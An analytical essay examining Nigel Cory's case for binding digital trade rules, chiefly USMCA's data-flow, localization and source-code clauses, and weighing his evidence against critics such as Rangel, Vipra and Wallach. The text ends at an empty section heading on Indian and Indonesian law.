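# The dispute over Nigel Cory's digital trade agenda: his critics, their arguments and the replies

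## What does Nigel Cory want, and how do his critics answer his evidence?

Digital trade rules are binding treaty terms on data transfers, data storage, software source code and the treatment of foreign digital products. The best-known are in the digital chapter of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in 2020. Supporters want to copy that chapter into other treaties because more and more governments control where companies may send and keep data. Opponents answer that the chapter reduces policy space, a government's freedom to make domestic law without breaching a treaty, while many legislatures are still deciding how to regulate privacy and artificial intelligence.

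Nigel Cory, a trade policy analyst in Washington, has argued for digital trade rules for about a decade. Few opponents argue with him by name. Most attack the rules, the technology companies that lobby for them, or the think tank where Cory did much of his research.

### The two sides and their funders

Cory spent eight years in Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, according to *Nigel Cory*, a profile by his employer, Crowell & Moring. He worked on the G20 and the Doha Round of world trade talks and was posted to Malaysia and Afghanistan. He then covered trade policy from 2015 to 2024 at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. His position has hardly changed in that time. In ITIF's *34 Countries and Counting Disrupt Global Economy* (2017), he was already urging the first Trump administration to negotiate trade agreements that "prohibit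 and eliminate digital barriers".

In August 2024 Cory joined the advisory affiliate of the law firm Crowell & Moring, now called Crowell Global Advisors. The hiring notice (Crowell & Moring, 2024) describes a government relations and public affairs business and quotes Cory on "the kind of counsel that companies need to help shape the business environment". He now advises paying clients, but his congressional testimony does not identify them. His tie to the think tank has not fully ended, since ITIF's *Nigel Cory* lists an April 2026 article on Japan's draft AI code.

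Technology companies pay for a good part of ITIF's work. Its *Our Supporters* names Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, alongside drug makers, railways, retailers and a few foundations. The list gives no amounts.

The most direct answer to Cory's evidence is *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (Rangel, Vipra and Wallach, 2026), published in May by the South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries. Lori Wallach directs Rethink Trade and Daniel Rangel is its research director; Jai Vipra studies AI policy and digital governance. Rethink Trade, which campaigns to replace trade rules "formed by and for the world's largest corporate powers", is a program of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group funded largely by foundations. The Hewlett Foundation's *American Economic Liberties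 Project* lists a grant of $800,000 for the year from October 2024, and the Ford Foundation's *American Economic Liberties Project* lists $200,000 in 2021. According to Grantable's *American Economic Liberties Project*, a compilation of US tax filings, the largest recorded donor is the Sandler Foundation, which gave $2.8 million of the $9.0 million in grants between 2020 and 2024.

Digital rights and consumer groups also oppose Cory's agenda, though civil liberties advocates are divided. In February 2024, some of them joined ITIF in a letter asking the Biden administration to support an open global internet. In many developing countries, the opposition is led by advocates of data sovereignty, the claim that a country or community should control the data generated there and share in its value. Cory has answered them in print, in language as sharp as theirs, and has called much of their case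 ideological.

### What the three clauses forbid

Three articles of USMCA's Chapter 19 matter most here. The wording below comes from the official text, the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023).

Under Article 19.11, the data-flow clause, no government may "prohibit or restrict" the electronic transfer of data across borders, personal data included, when the transfer is for the business of a "covered person". The term includes investors, investments and service suppliers from the three countries, but not the financial firms that a separate chapter covers. The clause does not limit where the data may go, so it protects a transfer from Mexico to Singapore as much as one from Mexico to Texas.

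A public policy exception allows a government to restrict transfers if the measure is necessary to achieve a legitimate public policy objective, does not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise a trade restriction, and restricts transfers no more than the objective requires. The exception's usefulness depends largely on how strictly tribunals read the last condition, known as the necessity test. A footnote narrows the exception further by ruling out measures that treat transfers differently solely because they cross a border and thereby put another party's service suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. A law that let a clinic send records to a contractor in the next city, but not to an equally secure one abroad, would risk failing this test unless the government could point to some difference other than the border.

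Article 19.12 deals with data localization, meaning legal requirements to store or process data inside a country. No government may make a covered person "use or locate computing facilities" in its territory as a condition for doing business there. The article has no public policy exception of its own. A government that wants to require local storage must rely on the chapter's exclusions, which cover public procurement and information that a government holds or that others process on its behalf, or on the general exceptions in Article 32.1 of the agreement. An annex to the chapter confirms that those exceptions include measures necessary to protect public morals. Rangel and colleagues write that the USMCA data rules contain only a public policy exception. That exception does not apply to Article 19.12, so the treaty is stricter on localization than their summary suggests, though the summary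 also omits the general exceptions.

Article 19.16, the source-code clause, bars governments from demanding source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use of foreign software. Regulators and courts may still require a company to hand over code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. A regulator that suspects a lending program of discrimination can therefore open a case and ask for the code. It is much more doubtful that the regulator could demand the code of every such program before sale.

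Defenders of the chapter want it to go further in places. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), published after Cory left the think tank, lists the procurement exclusion among the chapter's flaws.

### The argument of the 2026 testimony

*Maintaining American Innovation and Technology Leadership* (Cory 2026), Cory's written testimony of January 13 to the House Ways and Means trade subcommittee, begins with the cost structure of digital products. Software costs a great deal to develop and very little to copy. Suppose a program costs $100 million to write and earns $10 from each user. It breaks even at ten million users, and every user beyond that helps pay for the next program. A foreign law that closes off a market of three million users removes $30 million in potential revenue without reducing the development cost. A law that instead requires a separate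 local data center raises the company's costs. Cory calls such barriers "a tax on scale and an uncertainty shock to investment" because they cut revenue and make it harder to predict, which leaves companies with less to spend on research.

To show what is at stake, Cory cites US services exports of $1.153 trillion in 2024, of which $730 billion was digitally delivered, with a surplus of $282 billion. The official table he cites uses the label "digitally deliverable", which covers services a firm could send over a network as well as those it did send, so the $730 billion is best read as a ceiling. He also writes that "the sector", apparently meaning technology, funded $672.9 billion of American research and development in 2022, or 76 percent of the total, but that looks like the figure for all American business. By his own account, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Microsoft together spent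 $229 billion in the year to April 2024.

None of this disproves the mechanism, which is ordinary economics. But Cory never estimates in his ten-page statement how far research spending falls when a country adopts a given restriction.

He then argues that restrictions harm technology as well as company finances. He says AI developers who must separate data by country train on smaller, less varied datasets and improve their models more slowly, but he cites only a 2019 OECD paper on trade and data flows for this. His cybersecurity argument has better support. Security teams spot attacks by comparing signals from many countries, and Cory cites an analysis by Peter Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo, who found that localization impairs 13 of the 14 controls in ISO 27002, a leading international security standard. He also argues that restrictions hurt small exporters, because fixed compliance costs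 take up a larger share of their sales.

When the European Union regulates platforms, cloud services or AI, Cory says, other governments copy the law and often tighten it, a pattern he calls "copy-and-ratchet". He concedes that many of these laws "pursue legitimate objectives" but believes governments regularly use them as cover for industrial policy. He sees "AI sovereignty", the drive to keep AI systems and the data behind them under national control, as the next form of the same protectionism. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules mostly predate the internet, so he wants new ones that countries can enforce.

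Cory makes six recommendations, one of which is enforceable rules. He also wants the Office of the United States Trade Representative to treat digital barriers as seriously as tariffs and keep a public scoreboard of those barriers. He supports export finance for American technology in emerging markets and escalating trade responses to governments that single out US firms. With allies, he would build common privacy certification and agreed safeguards for police access to data, and he supports a lasting WTO ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. His sixth recommendation is to treat restrictive AI sovereignty as a trade barrier.

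In his most consequential proposal, Cory suggests that Congress treat localization, forced disclosure and similar demands as "presumptively trade-restrictive unless clearly necessary and proportionate". This would apply the logic of Article 19.11 to American trade policy as a whole, requiring the government that regulates to justify its demands.

### Counting the barriers

Cory still bases his claim that barriers are multiplying on a count he made with ITIF research assistant Luke Dascoli for the think tank's *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally* (2021). They found 67 localization measures in 35 countries in 2017 and 144 in 62 countries in 2021, with another 38 under consideration. China had 29, India 12, Russia 9 and Turkey 7, together about 40 percent of the total. The IT Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies, helped pay for the study.

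Cory and Dascoli counted explicit requirements to keep data at home and also "de facto" localization, where the conditions on a transfer are so costly or uncertain that firms store data locally to be safe. Each entry in their appendix counts once, whatever its reach, so China's telecommunications regulations count the same as Australia's law on electronic health records or a fine that Rwanda's regulator imposed on one phone company. Many entries are old, including Belgian tax rules from 1992, Canadian provincial laws from 2003 and Azerbaijan's privacy law from 2010. If the 2017 list omitted any of these older laws, some of the rise from 67 to 144 measures may reflect a wider search rather than new legislation.

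Rangel and colleagues criticize the count on different grounds, arguing mainly that trade can grow despite many restrictions. Global Trade Alert, a database at the University of St. Gallen, recorded 769 potentially restrictive measures on iron and steel alone between 2009 and 2021. Yet world iron and steel exports reached $586 billion in 2021, $170 billion more than in 2017. Rangel and colleagues conclude that barriers may affect trade but "by no means halt trade flows". They call ITIF "a Big Tech-funded think tank" and name Cory and Dascoli only in a footnote.

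The critics are right about the funding, and their point is stronger than they make it because an industry grant supported this particular study. The funding is a reason to check the study's method, but it can't show whether the method is sound. The steel comparison shows that the number of trade measures indicates very little about the volume of trade, so the figure of 144 is not alarming in itself, but the comparison shows no more than that. The two totals come from different compilers using different definitions. One lists measures in force, while the other records interventions over thirteen years. Steel was also unusually expensive in 2021, so part of the rise in export value reflects prices rather than tonnage. Growth despite barriers also doesn't show how much trade would have grown without them. Cory's complaint is that barriers raise costs and reduce productivity, which can happen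 even while an industry's exports grow.

The two sides disagree more fundamentally about what counts as a barrier. Rangel and colleagues accuse industry of stretching the term "data localization" to cover any regulation of data flows. They point out that the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, sets conditions for sending personal data abroad but does not require anyone to keep data in Europe. Cory and Dascoli accept that ordinary privacy laws do not restrict digital trade, but they warn that the GDPR could become the world's largest de facto localization framework. *Costs of Data Protectionism*, a review of the empirical research, only partly supports the critics' usage, since it groups "conditional flow regimes" with outright bans as restrictions on transfer. The critics' own figures also fit poorly with their claim that barriers are few. They report that about 75 percent of countries put some condition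 on cross-border transfers, far more than the 62 in the study they criticize. The critics regard these conditions as normal lawmaking in a young field, whereas Cory would count their spread as contagion.

### The cost model

The critics' comparison does not address the study's economic estimates, and the cost model behind those estimates does not use the count of 144 measures. Cory and Dascoli needed scores for many countries going back to 1998, so they built a proxy from the OECD's Product Market Regulation indicators, which rate from 0 to 6 how far a country's rules hinder competition. Up to 2013, their "data restrictiveness index" averages two indicators, administrative barriers to startups and regulatory opacity. For 2018, it averages five others, including the complexity of regulatory procedures and barriers in service sectors.

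They multiplied each country's index by the data intensity of each industry, which they took from American software spending per worker, and ran regressions of this form on 28 developed countries:

ln(outcome) = constant + θ × (index × data intensity) + fixed effects + error

Cory and Dascoli compared output, productivity and prices with the previous year's index. For output, θ was −0.073, which they read as a loss of about 7 percent for each one-point rise in the index. They also report a 2.9 percent loss in productivity and a 1.5 percent rise in prices. All three figures are cumulative over five years. They then applied these rates to four countries outside the sample, using the change in each country's index between 2013 and 2018.

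| Country | Output | Productivity | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | −9.1% | −3.7% | +1.9% |
| Indonesia | −7.8% | −3.2% | +1.6% |
| Russia | −4.9% | −2.0% | +1.0% |
| China | −1.7% | −0.7% | +0.4% |

These numbers are weak evidence. The index measures red tape in general, and judging by their names, none of its components concerns data transfers. A country where it takes months to register a company would be scored as restricting data. Cory and Dascoli chose the index because it covers many years and varies widely between countries, and they expected a newer OECD index of digital services restrictions to replace it eventually.

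The regression also shows less than they conclude from it. Its fixed effects remove everything that affects a whole country in a given year, including any effect of the index common to all industries. The regression therefore tests only whether data-heavy industries do worse than others in the same country where regulation is heavier. Calculating a national loss from this comparison requires assuming that the common effect is zero. The study also presents its "output" measure as trade, although it covers all production, including domestic sales.

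The country estimates are even weaker. They depend on changes between 2013 and 2018, but the way the index was calculated also changed in that period, and the correlation between the two years' scores is only 0.51. Cory and Dascoli picked the four countries partly because their scores agreed with the list of localization measures. They also put the rise in the index at 1.0 point for both South Africa and Indonesia, which at 7 percent a point should give about 7 percent for each, not 9.1 and 7.8 percent. They do call their results "indicative" and warn that the proxy may misjudge individual countries, but the study's key takeaways omit that warning.

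The general claim has better support from outside the dispute. OECD's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* estimates that full fragmentation, with data cut off at every border, would cost 4.5 percent of global GDP, while open regimes with safeguards could add 1.7 percent. No government in this dispute proposes full fragmentation, and the first figure can't be used to estimate the cost of a single localization law. It does support Cory's view that closing borders to data is expensive. The estimated gain, however, comes from combining openness with safeguards. Most of Cory's critics say they want safeguards too, but they doubt that a government bound by Article 19.11 could keep them.

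## Could these rules stop governments from regulating data and AI?

The critics' case depends on how a trade tribunal would apply the data-flow clause. Rangel and colleagues argue that almost any rule about data could breach it, that the government would then have to defend the rule under the public policy exception, and that such defenses nearly always fail. They make a strong case that a law could easily breach the clause, but a weaker one that the defense would nearly always fail.

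### What counts as a restriction

The critics take their definition of a restriction under Article 19.11 from a 2012 WTO case about China's export limits on raw materials. In that case, the Appellate Body described a restriction as "something that has a limiting effect". If a USMCA panel adopted that reading, a government could breach the clause without banning anything. A privacy law that lets companies send personal data only to countries with adequate protection has a limiting effect, and so does a rule that requires companies to get consent first. WTO rulings do not bind USMCA panels, but panels often consult them.

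Rangel and colleagues extend the definition to laws that do not mention borders. One is the EU's Data Act, which makes companies share some data with public bodies and other firms. They report that the US Chamber of Commerce has already attacked it as a restriction on data flows. They also discuss deletion orders, such as the one the US Federal Trade Commission issued in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had built facial recognition models from its customers' pictures. They argue that a 3.3 percent tax on sales of personal data, which a Washington state legislator proposed in 2017, would restrict transfers if it discouraged sales to foreign buyers.

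The tax example is the weakest of these. Article 32.3 of USMCA excludes taxation measures from the agreement, with exceptions aimed mainly at discriminatory taxes, and the critics do not discuss this exclusion. The data-flow clause would probably not apply to a tax that fell equally on domestic and foreign sales.

The critics also overstate the danger to American security laws. In 2024 Congress barred data brokers from transferring sensitive personal data to foreign adversaries, and a Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bans or limits bulk transfers to "countries of concern". But US trade agreements since 2003 have let each government judge its own security needs, as Rangel and colleagues themselves explain, and USMCA has an exception of this kind. Their worry makes more sense for a WTO agreement, because the WTO's security exception is narrower and panels twice rejected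 American attempts to use it in December 2022.

Ordinary privacy law is a better example for the critics. *USTR Tai's Justification to Take a Time-out on Digital Trade* (2023) gives the reply of ITIF, the think tank where Cory then worked, and is best read as the organization's position rather than his own words. It argues that trade rules "only become a problem when domestic laws and regulations are discriminatory" and also form an unnecessary, disproportionate barrier. It points out that USMCA did not undermine California's Consumer Privacy Act and would not have blocked a proposed federal privacy law.

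Those are easy cases because, unlike the GDPR, neither makes transfers abroad depend on the destination's privacy protection. ITIF's summary also describes a more lenient rule than the one in the treaty. A restriction breaches Article 19.11 whether or not it discriminates, and the exception doesn't cover a law that is either discriminatory or more restrictive than necessary.

Wallach has erred in the opposite direction. At a 2024 debate described in Barfield's *US Digital Trade Policy Is in Limbo. . . and That's Not Good* (2024), she said USMCA's rules "don't allow governments to limit data flows under any circumstances". The public policy exception allows governments to do so when they meet its conditions. The American Enterprise Institute's *No, Debates over Artificial Intelligence Regulation Do Not Preclude Digital Trade Rules* bases its reply on this exception, and the Stimson Center's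 *The Biden Digital Trade Policy That Wasn't* argues that such agreements already leave governments room to regulate. How much room they leave depends on whether the exception works.

### The 46 failed defenses

The critics who say USMCA's public policy exception does not work cite Rangel (2022), *WTO General Exceptions*, a study that Wallach edited for the consumer group Public Citizen. Rangel examined WTO rulings from 1995 to 2021 in which a government broke a rule and invoked the general exceptions in the WTO's goods or services agreement. Governments succeeded in 2 of 48 attempts. USMCA's exception borrows much of its wording from those general exceptions.

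| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Tribunal did not consider the exception | 8 |
| Law did not fit an aim the exception covers | 9 |
| Law was not "necessary" to the aim | 14 |
| Law did not "relate to" the aim | 3 |
| Government applied the law in a discriminatory way | 12 |
| Defense succeeded | 2 |

Rangel reports the "necessary" and "relate to" failures as one total of 17, but his case lists show that 14 defenses failed the necessity test, fewer than a third of all the defenses. The ban on arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination was harder to satisfy. Only 14 defenses reached that test, and 12 of them failed it.

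The figure of 46 out of 48 is accurate, but it is a poor guide to the odds facing a typical privacy law. Rangel included only laws that a tribunal had already found in breach, so he left out France's asbestos ban, which survived a Canadian challenge because the Appellate Body found no breach. He also counted each exception separately, so Brazil's tax measures and Indonesia's import licensing rules each appear three times, and the 48 attempts come from about 33 disputes. Some of the losing measures, such as American tariffs on Chinese goods, had little to do with consumer protection. Governments also tend to bring cases they expect to win, and by Rangel's own figures the defending country loses about 91 percent of all WTO cases that reach a final ruling.

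The WTO exceptions also cover a fixed list of aims, whereas Article 19.11 accepts any "legitimate public policy objective". A government defending a data law would therefore be less likely to fail at the stages in the first two rows of the table. Even without those rows, however, governments won only 2 of 31 attempts.

The defenses that failed over discrimination show that privacy laws might be vulnerable if they exempt some companies or countries. In a case about internet gambling, the Appellate Body accepted that American bans were necessary to protect public morals, but the United States lost because it had not shown that the bans applied equally to domestic companies taking remote bets on horse races. Brazil lost its defense of a ban on imported retreaded tires because it exempted its neighbors in Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. The tribunal did not object to the aim of either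 law.

A government can sometimes fix such a flaw. The two successful defenses involved American rules protecting sea turtles and dolphins, and the United States won each case only after it had lost and revised the policy. Privacy laws contain many exemptions too. A government that lets data go to one country but not another would have to show that the difference in protection explains its choice.

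Legislatures seldom pass laws for one reason, which makes the laws harder to defend under trade-rule exceptions. Meyer (2022), in *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions*, argues that the prevailing legal approaches excuse a law only so far as it pursues a single permitted aim. Suppose a parliament requires local storage partly to protect medical records and partly to win votes from members who want business for local cloud companies. The second motive could defeat a defense based on the first. Cory would consider that the right result, since he believes governments use privacy as cover for industrial policy. The critics think it penalizes the compromises that get laws passed.

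The necessity test is less severe than the critics suggest. Under WTO case law, the government must show that its law contributes to its aim. The challenger must then identify a less restrictive alternative that would achieve the same level of protection. Rangel explained this in 2022, but Rangel and colleagues leave it out of their 2026 paper when they discuss Australia's law on electronic health records, which limits where companies may store copies. They suggest that a challenger could propose a voluntary privacy certification scheme that they consider weak. A weaker scheme would not provide the same protection, so it should not defeat the law.

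The wording still matters. Simon Lester, a trade law scholar at the 2024 debate, distinguished between requiring a law to be "necessary" to a public goal and requiring it to be "related" to one. In Rangel's count, 61 percent of defenses failed the stricter "necessary" test and 37.5 percent failed the "related" test, though only eight defenses faced the "related" test.

The WTO record matters most for data localization, because a government defending a local storage law would have to rely on USMCA's general exceptions, which incorporate WTO language. Sweden requires companies to keep a copy of their accounting records in the country but lets them store other copies abroad. A USMCA country with the same rule would probably breach Article 19.12 and then have to defend it under those exceptions, and such defenses have usually failed at the WTO.

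### Three ways to write the rules

Rangel and colleagues do not oppose every treaty term on data. They compare USMCA with Mercosur's 2021 agreement on electronic commerce and with the EU-New Zealand trade agreement, concluded in 2022.

| | USMCA | Mercosur | EU-New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Do not prohibit or restrict transfers | Allow transfers | Do not use four listed kinds of restriction |
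| Destinations | Any country | Any country | The other party only |
| Data localization | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Necessity test | Yes, for transfers | No | Not for privacy measures |
| Discrimination test | Yes | Yes | Not for privacy measures |

The critics say Mercosur's duty to "allow" transfers leaves room for conditions that USMCA's ban on restrictions does not. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Mercosur's exception covers measures "inconsistent with" the duty, which implies that some limits breach it. The more important change is that Mercosur drops the necessity test and applies its exception to data localization as well as transfers. But it keeps the discrimination test, and most of the WTO defenses that reached that test failed it.

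The EU-New Zealand agreement gives governments much more freedom to protect privacy. It prohibits four practices, including requiring data to be kept at home and forbidding its storage in the other party's territory. It then lets each side adopt the measures "it deems appropriate" to protect personal data, including rules on transfers. A tribunal would find it hard to reject a measure reasonably connected to privacy. For other aims, such as protecting industrial data, a government must still rely on the WTO-style exceptions.

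A government could also use this freedom for protectionism by presenting a local storage rule as a privacy measure, and the other side would have little legal recourse. The EU has already accepted a tighter exception in its 2023 deal with Japan, which covers a privacy law only if the law provides ways to transfer data under general, objectively worded conditions. Rangel and colleagues call this backsliding, but the condition gives a tribunal some way to detect abuse without deciding whether each law is necessary.

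### A hypothetical challenge by Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition service from photographs it collected online. French, Dutch, Italian and Greek regulators fined it and ordered it to delete data about people in their countries. Clearview refused, arguing that it has no office or customers in the EU. Nobody has challenged these orders under a trade agreement. No USMCA-style clause binds the United States and the EU, but Rangel and colleagues ask what would happen if one did.

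Clearview could not bring the case itself and would have to persuade the US government to do so. The government would then have to show that the orders restrict transfers for the business of a covered person. Clearview would probably qualify as an American service supplier, although its claim to have no European customers would make the case awkward to argue.

The United States would then point to a regulator's order to stop collecting photographs of French residents and to delete photographs already on American servers. The ban on collection plainly limits a flow of data from France. The deletion requirement is harder to call a transfer restriction, since it limits what the company may keep rather than where it may send it. On the broad reading of "restrict", a panel could still find a breach, at least for the ban on collection.

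France would have to defend the order under the public policy exception, and the order should pass the necessity test. Privacy is a legitimate objective, and deleting unlawfully collected face data serves it directly. The United States might propose a less restrictive alternative, such as letting people opt out. France could reply that an opt-out offers less protection, because people who do not know that Clearview has their photographs would never use it.

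France would next have to show that it treats similar companies alike. Its defence would be strong if it had issued the same orders to French companies that collected images of faces without permission, but the American case would be much stronger if it had let a French competitor do so. The footnote about treating transfers differently when they cross a border should cause little trouble, because the order concerns how Clearview obtained the data.

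France would probably win, but it would first have to justify an ordinary act of privacy enforcement in a long case. If it lost, the panel could not cancel the order, but the United States could impose retaliatory tariffs until France withdrew it. Under the EU-New Zealand text, the case would probably fail at the outset, because a deletion order is not one of the four banned practices and the privacy exception also protects it. Rangel and colleagues think it "entirely likely" that Clearview would call such orders illegal trade barriers. Clearview might well do so, but they do not show that a panel would agree.

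### Source code and AI audits

Critics also object to the source-code clause, which lets regulators demand code only for a "specific" investigation, inspection or similar proceeding. They argue that "specific" limits regulators to individual cases, while AI regulation increasingly calls for routine checks. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warns that the clause could obstruct "proactive and continuous monitoring" of high-risk systems. It adds that USMCA defines "algorithm" broadly enough to cover descriptions of how a system works, which governments might want companies to file in public registries.

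Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy*, a brief for British policymakers published by the University of Oxford. They argue that secrecy clauses complicate audits and recommend that governments remove them or rewrite them to protect trade secrets without blocking oversight. The brief is academic work but has some connection to the campaign against the rules. One contributor, Kristina Irion, also co-wrote a 2016 study on trade and privacy that Rangel and colleagues credit with starting the EU's debate about data flows.

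According to Public Citizen's *Statement for the Record* (2024), the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP and others joined it in May 2023 in raising concerns that secrecy rights could thwart tests for racial bias. Public Citizen overstates the restriction when it says USMCA-style terms limit access to "known violations of law". The exception mentions inspections and examinations, and neither requires a known violation. A regulator that selected a hiring program for an audit could reasonably call the audit a specific inspection.

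A rule requiring every developer to submit code before release is much harder to fit into the exception, because a standing requirement is not naturally a "specific" examination. Because the clause has no public policy exception, the government would again depend on the general exceptions. The clause also limits access to regulators and courts, while Public Citizen wants academic researchers, unions and congressional committees to have it too. A law that made foreign companies open their code to researchers before sale could breach the clause.

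Two limits reduce the danger for AI policy. The clause protects software owned by a person of *another* USMCA country, so it does not stop an American agency from demanding code from an American developer. And many tests of AI systems do not require source code. Public Citizen cites the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made in August 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. A law could make such tests compulsory by requiring access to a working model, but not to its code. The clause would be an obstacle when regulators needed to inspect the code itself, for instance to learn why a program gives biased results.

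### Why nobody has tested the clauses

No government appears to have taken a dispute under USMCA's data-flow, localization or source-code clause to a panel. Barfield reports that Jonathan McHale of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby, defended the rules at the 2024 debate by saying that Canada and other countries had passed digital regulations since USMCA without American objections under the agreement. ITIF likewise argues that countries with several digital trade agreements have continued to legislate.

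ITIF names no foreign law as an example, but Quebec's privacy law is a good one. The province passed it in 2021, a year after USMCA took effect, and it requires companies to assess the risks before sending personal data outside Quebec. That requirement is a restriction on the critics' broad reading, but no government appears to have challenged it before a panel.

Washington did start a digital dispute with Canada in August 2024, a few months after McHale spoke, by requesting formal consultations over Canada's digital services tax. It relied on USMCA's rules against discrimination in services and investment rather than on the data clauses. No panel ruled, because Canada abandoned the tax under political pressure in June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks.

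Companies can also use trade arguments to lobby against a law without a legal case. Apple and Google called South Korea's 2021 law on app stores discriminatory because it mainly affected American firms. The AI Now Institute concedes that this was not a credible legal threat, since the US-Korea agreement lacked USMCA's broad nondiscrimination rule. South Korea passed the law anyway, so the episode is poor evidence that such lobbying stops legislation.

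The lack of disputes is therefore modest evidence that governments can regulate in practice, but very weak evidence of what the clauses mean. Only governments can bring these cases, and they may hold back because they have similar laws of their own or because tariffs work faster. The record of disputes also omits any bill that officials dropped after their trade lawyers warned them. Critics who say the rules deter legislation would need to find such bills, but their main examples are laws that governments passed or proposals that failed for other reasons.

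## Would the rules help or harm developing countries?

Besides objecting to the loss of regulatory freedom, advocates of data sovereignty argue that poorer countries supply the data for an industry whose profits go abroad, and that digital trade rules would make this arrangement permanent. Cory replies that keeping data at home makes these countries poorer and less secure.

### Who profits from the data

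Cooke writes that technology companies from rich countries "extract and carry off a new type of raw material: data" (*In the Data Age, Digital Sovereignty Is a Decolonization Project*). This data includes detailed profiles of people's health, finances and politics. Peoples Dispatch, a left-wing news site, expects digital trade deals to influence who controls AI as well, because foreign companies run most of the cloud systems that AI needs.

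The digital economy is unequal. In *Data and Digital Trade Law*, a paper for the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), Maciel (2026) reports that the United States and China have more than half of the world's largest data centers. Three American companies receive 65 percent of global spending on cloud infrastructure. Services that can be delivered over a network make up 56 percent of services exports worldwide but only about 16 percent in the least developed countries.

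The comparison with raw materials fails in one respect, because a country that exports data still has it. The country usually lacks computing power, skilled people and access to the data that companies hold, and a storage law supplies none of these by itself. If an American platform moves its Kenyan users' records to a server in Nairobi, it still owns the software and earns the advertising revenue. For this reason Maciel doubts that localization alone can change who profits, and favors combining data policy with competition law. Some governments are also considering laws that make companies share data, though the data-flow clause could restrict such laws if it is as broad as the critics say.

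### Local industry and its costs

Some governments want to protect young digital companies until they can compete. Maciel adds that when data moves freely, foreign companies have less reason to do advanced computing and research in the countries where they collect it, so fewer local engineers learn from them.

Cory and Sinha (2025) themselves write, in *The Case for U.S. Leadership on Global Data Governance*, that localization raises costs for American companies and gives an advantage to local firms, which are more likely to use local computing services already. They mean this as a criticism, but for an industry ministry it may be the purpose of the law. The benefit to the country then depends on whether protection produces competitive companies or only higher prices. The studies that Maciel reviews give mixed results. Localization may raise domestic firms' revenue while reducing choice and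 quality for their customers. Data centers also employ relatively few skilled workers.

Cory's side puts more weight on the costs of data restrictions. *The Cost of Data Localization Policies* (Cory, Dascoli and Clay, 2022) predicted that restrictions then taking effect in Bangladesh, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Pakistan and Vietnam would reduce trade and make imports more expensive. These were a model's predictions rather than measured losses.

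Cory's claim about small firms has some independent support. Maciel, who is more sympathetic than Cory to governments keeping room to regulate, agrees that differing privacy rules raise compliance costs and that small businesses suffer most. She also cites a joint OECD-WTO estimate that open data flows with safeguards could raise GDP in lower-income economies by more than 4 percent, over twice the global gain. But the OECD and WTO also warn in the same work that foreign companies may hesitate to send data to a country with no privacy law. A poor country that wants to sell data services therefore needs a privacy law as well as open data flows.

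The study by Swire and Kennedy-Mayo that Cory cites is good evidence that localization makes a security team's work harder, though it does not show how many more breaches result. Many governments have a different security aim, keeping foreign authorities away from their citizens' data. Localization is a weak tool for that too. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from companies under their jurisdiction wherever they store it, so a local server run by an American provider offers limited protection.

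### African positions between the two sides

The African Union's 2022 Data Policy Framework discourages localization but allows it for some sensitive data. A health ministry following it could keep genetic records in the country without requiring every online shop to rent a local server.

The digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area encourages data to move within Africa and calls for governments to pool resources for data centers and cloud systems. This addresses a practical weakness of national data localization, since many African countries are too small to support a competitive cloud industry. It also requires each government to trust its neighbors with its data.

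Maciel likewise calls the choice between free data flows and forced localization "unrealistic". She proposes exceptions for particular sectors and development aims, and binding promises of technical help. Cory would probably see such exceptions as an opening for protectionism. USMCA's public policy exception might not cover a law intended to build a local industry, because a panel could reject that aim.

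### Chinese cloud providers

Cory also argues that localization can replace dependence on American companies with dependence on Chinese ones. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Cory 2026), he says that American companies in Southeast Asia oppose local storage requirements, while Chinese platforms advertise that they will comply. His main example is Alibaba Cloud, whose general manager for India called the country's move toward localization "a big opportunity".

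The example shows that a Chinese company saw a commercial advantage, but not that the advantage lasted. Cory had already used the quotation in 2021, and Alibaba Cloud closed its Indian data centers in 2024.

The evidence on prices is also thin. In his January testimony to the House, Cory wrote that Chinese providers use "deep discounting (50-80 percent of U.S. providers)" and gave no source. If he meant discounts of 50 to 80 percent, a service that costs $100 from an American company would cost $20 to $50 from a Chinese one. If he meant prices at 50 to 80 percent of the American level, it would cost $50 to $80. ITPro's *Alibaba Cloud is in a "race to the bottom" on pricing* reports that the company cut its prices outside China by an average of 23 percent and by as much as 59 percent on some products. This confirms aggressive pricing, but the cuts are from Alibaba's own earlier prices, not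 from those of American rivals.

Cory's stronger argument is that American companies must answer to independent courts and publish reports on government requests for data, while Chinese companies can't effectively refuse their government. He concedes that public evidence cannot settle whether Beijing deliberately collects foreign data through these companies, and he cites the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who reads China's intelligence law more cautiously. He also says that storage laws in Vietnam and Indonesia conflict with Chinese companies' duty to hand over data to Beijing. This gives the Vietnamese and Indonesian governments a reason to keep those laws, although Cory doubts that regulators in the region have the resources to enforce them.

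Most countries that depend on foreign clouds still depend on American companies. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, observes that Washington's support for open data flows partly serves those companies' interests, though that does not make Washington's concerns about fragmentation wrong. A ban on localization would remove one selling point of Chinese companies but would not make American services cheaper. CSIS's *An Overview of Global Cloud Competition* finds that economic development matters most to governments in Africa, South America and Asia when they consider these risks. Cory seems to recognize the problem, since he also wants American development finance for data centers in Indonesia, Vietnam and the Philippines.

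### Did American pressure change Indian and Indonesian law?

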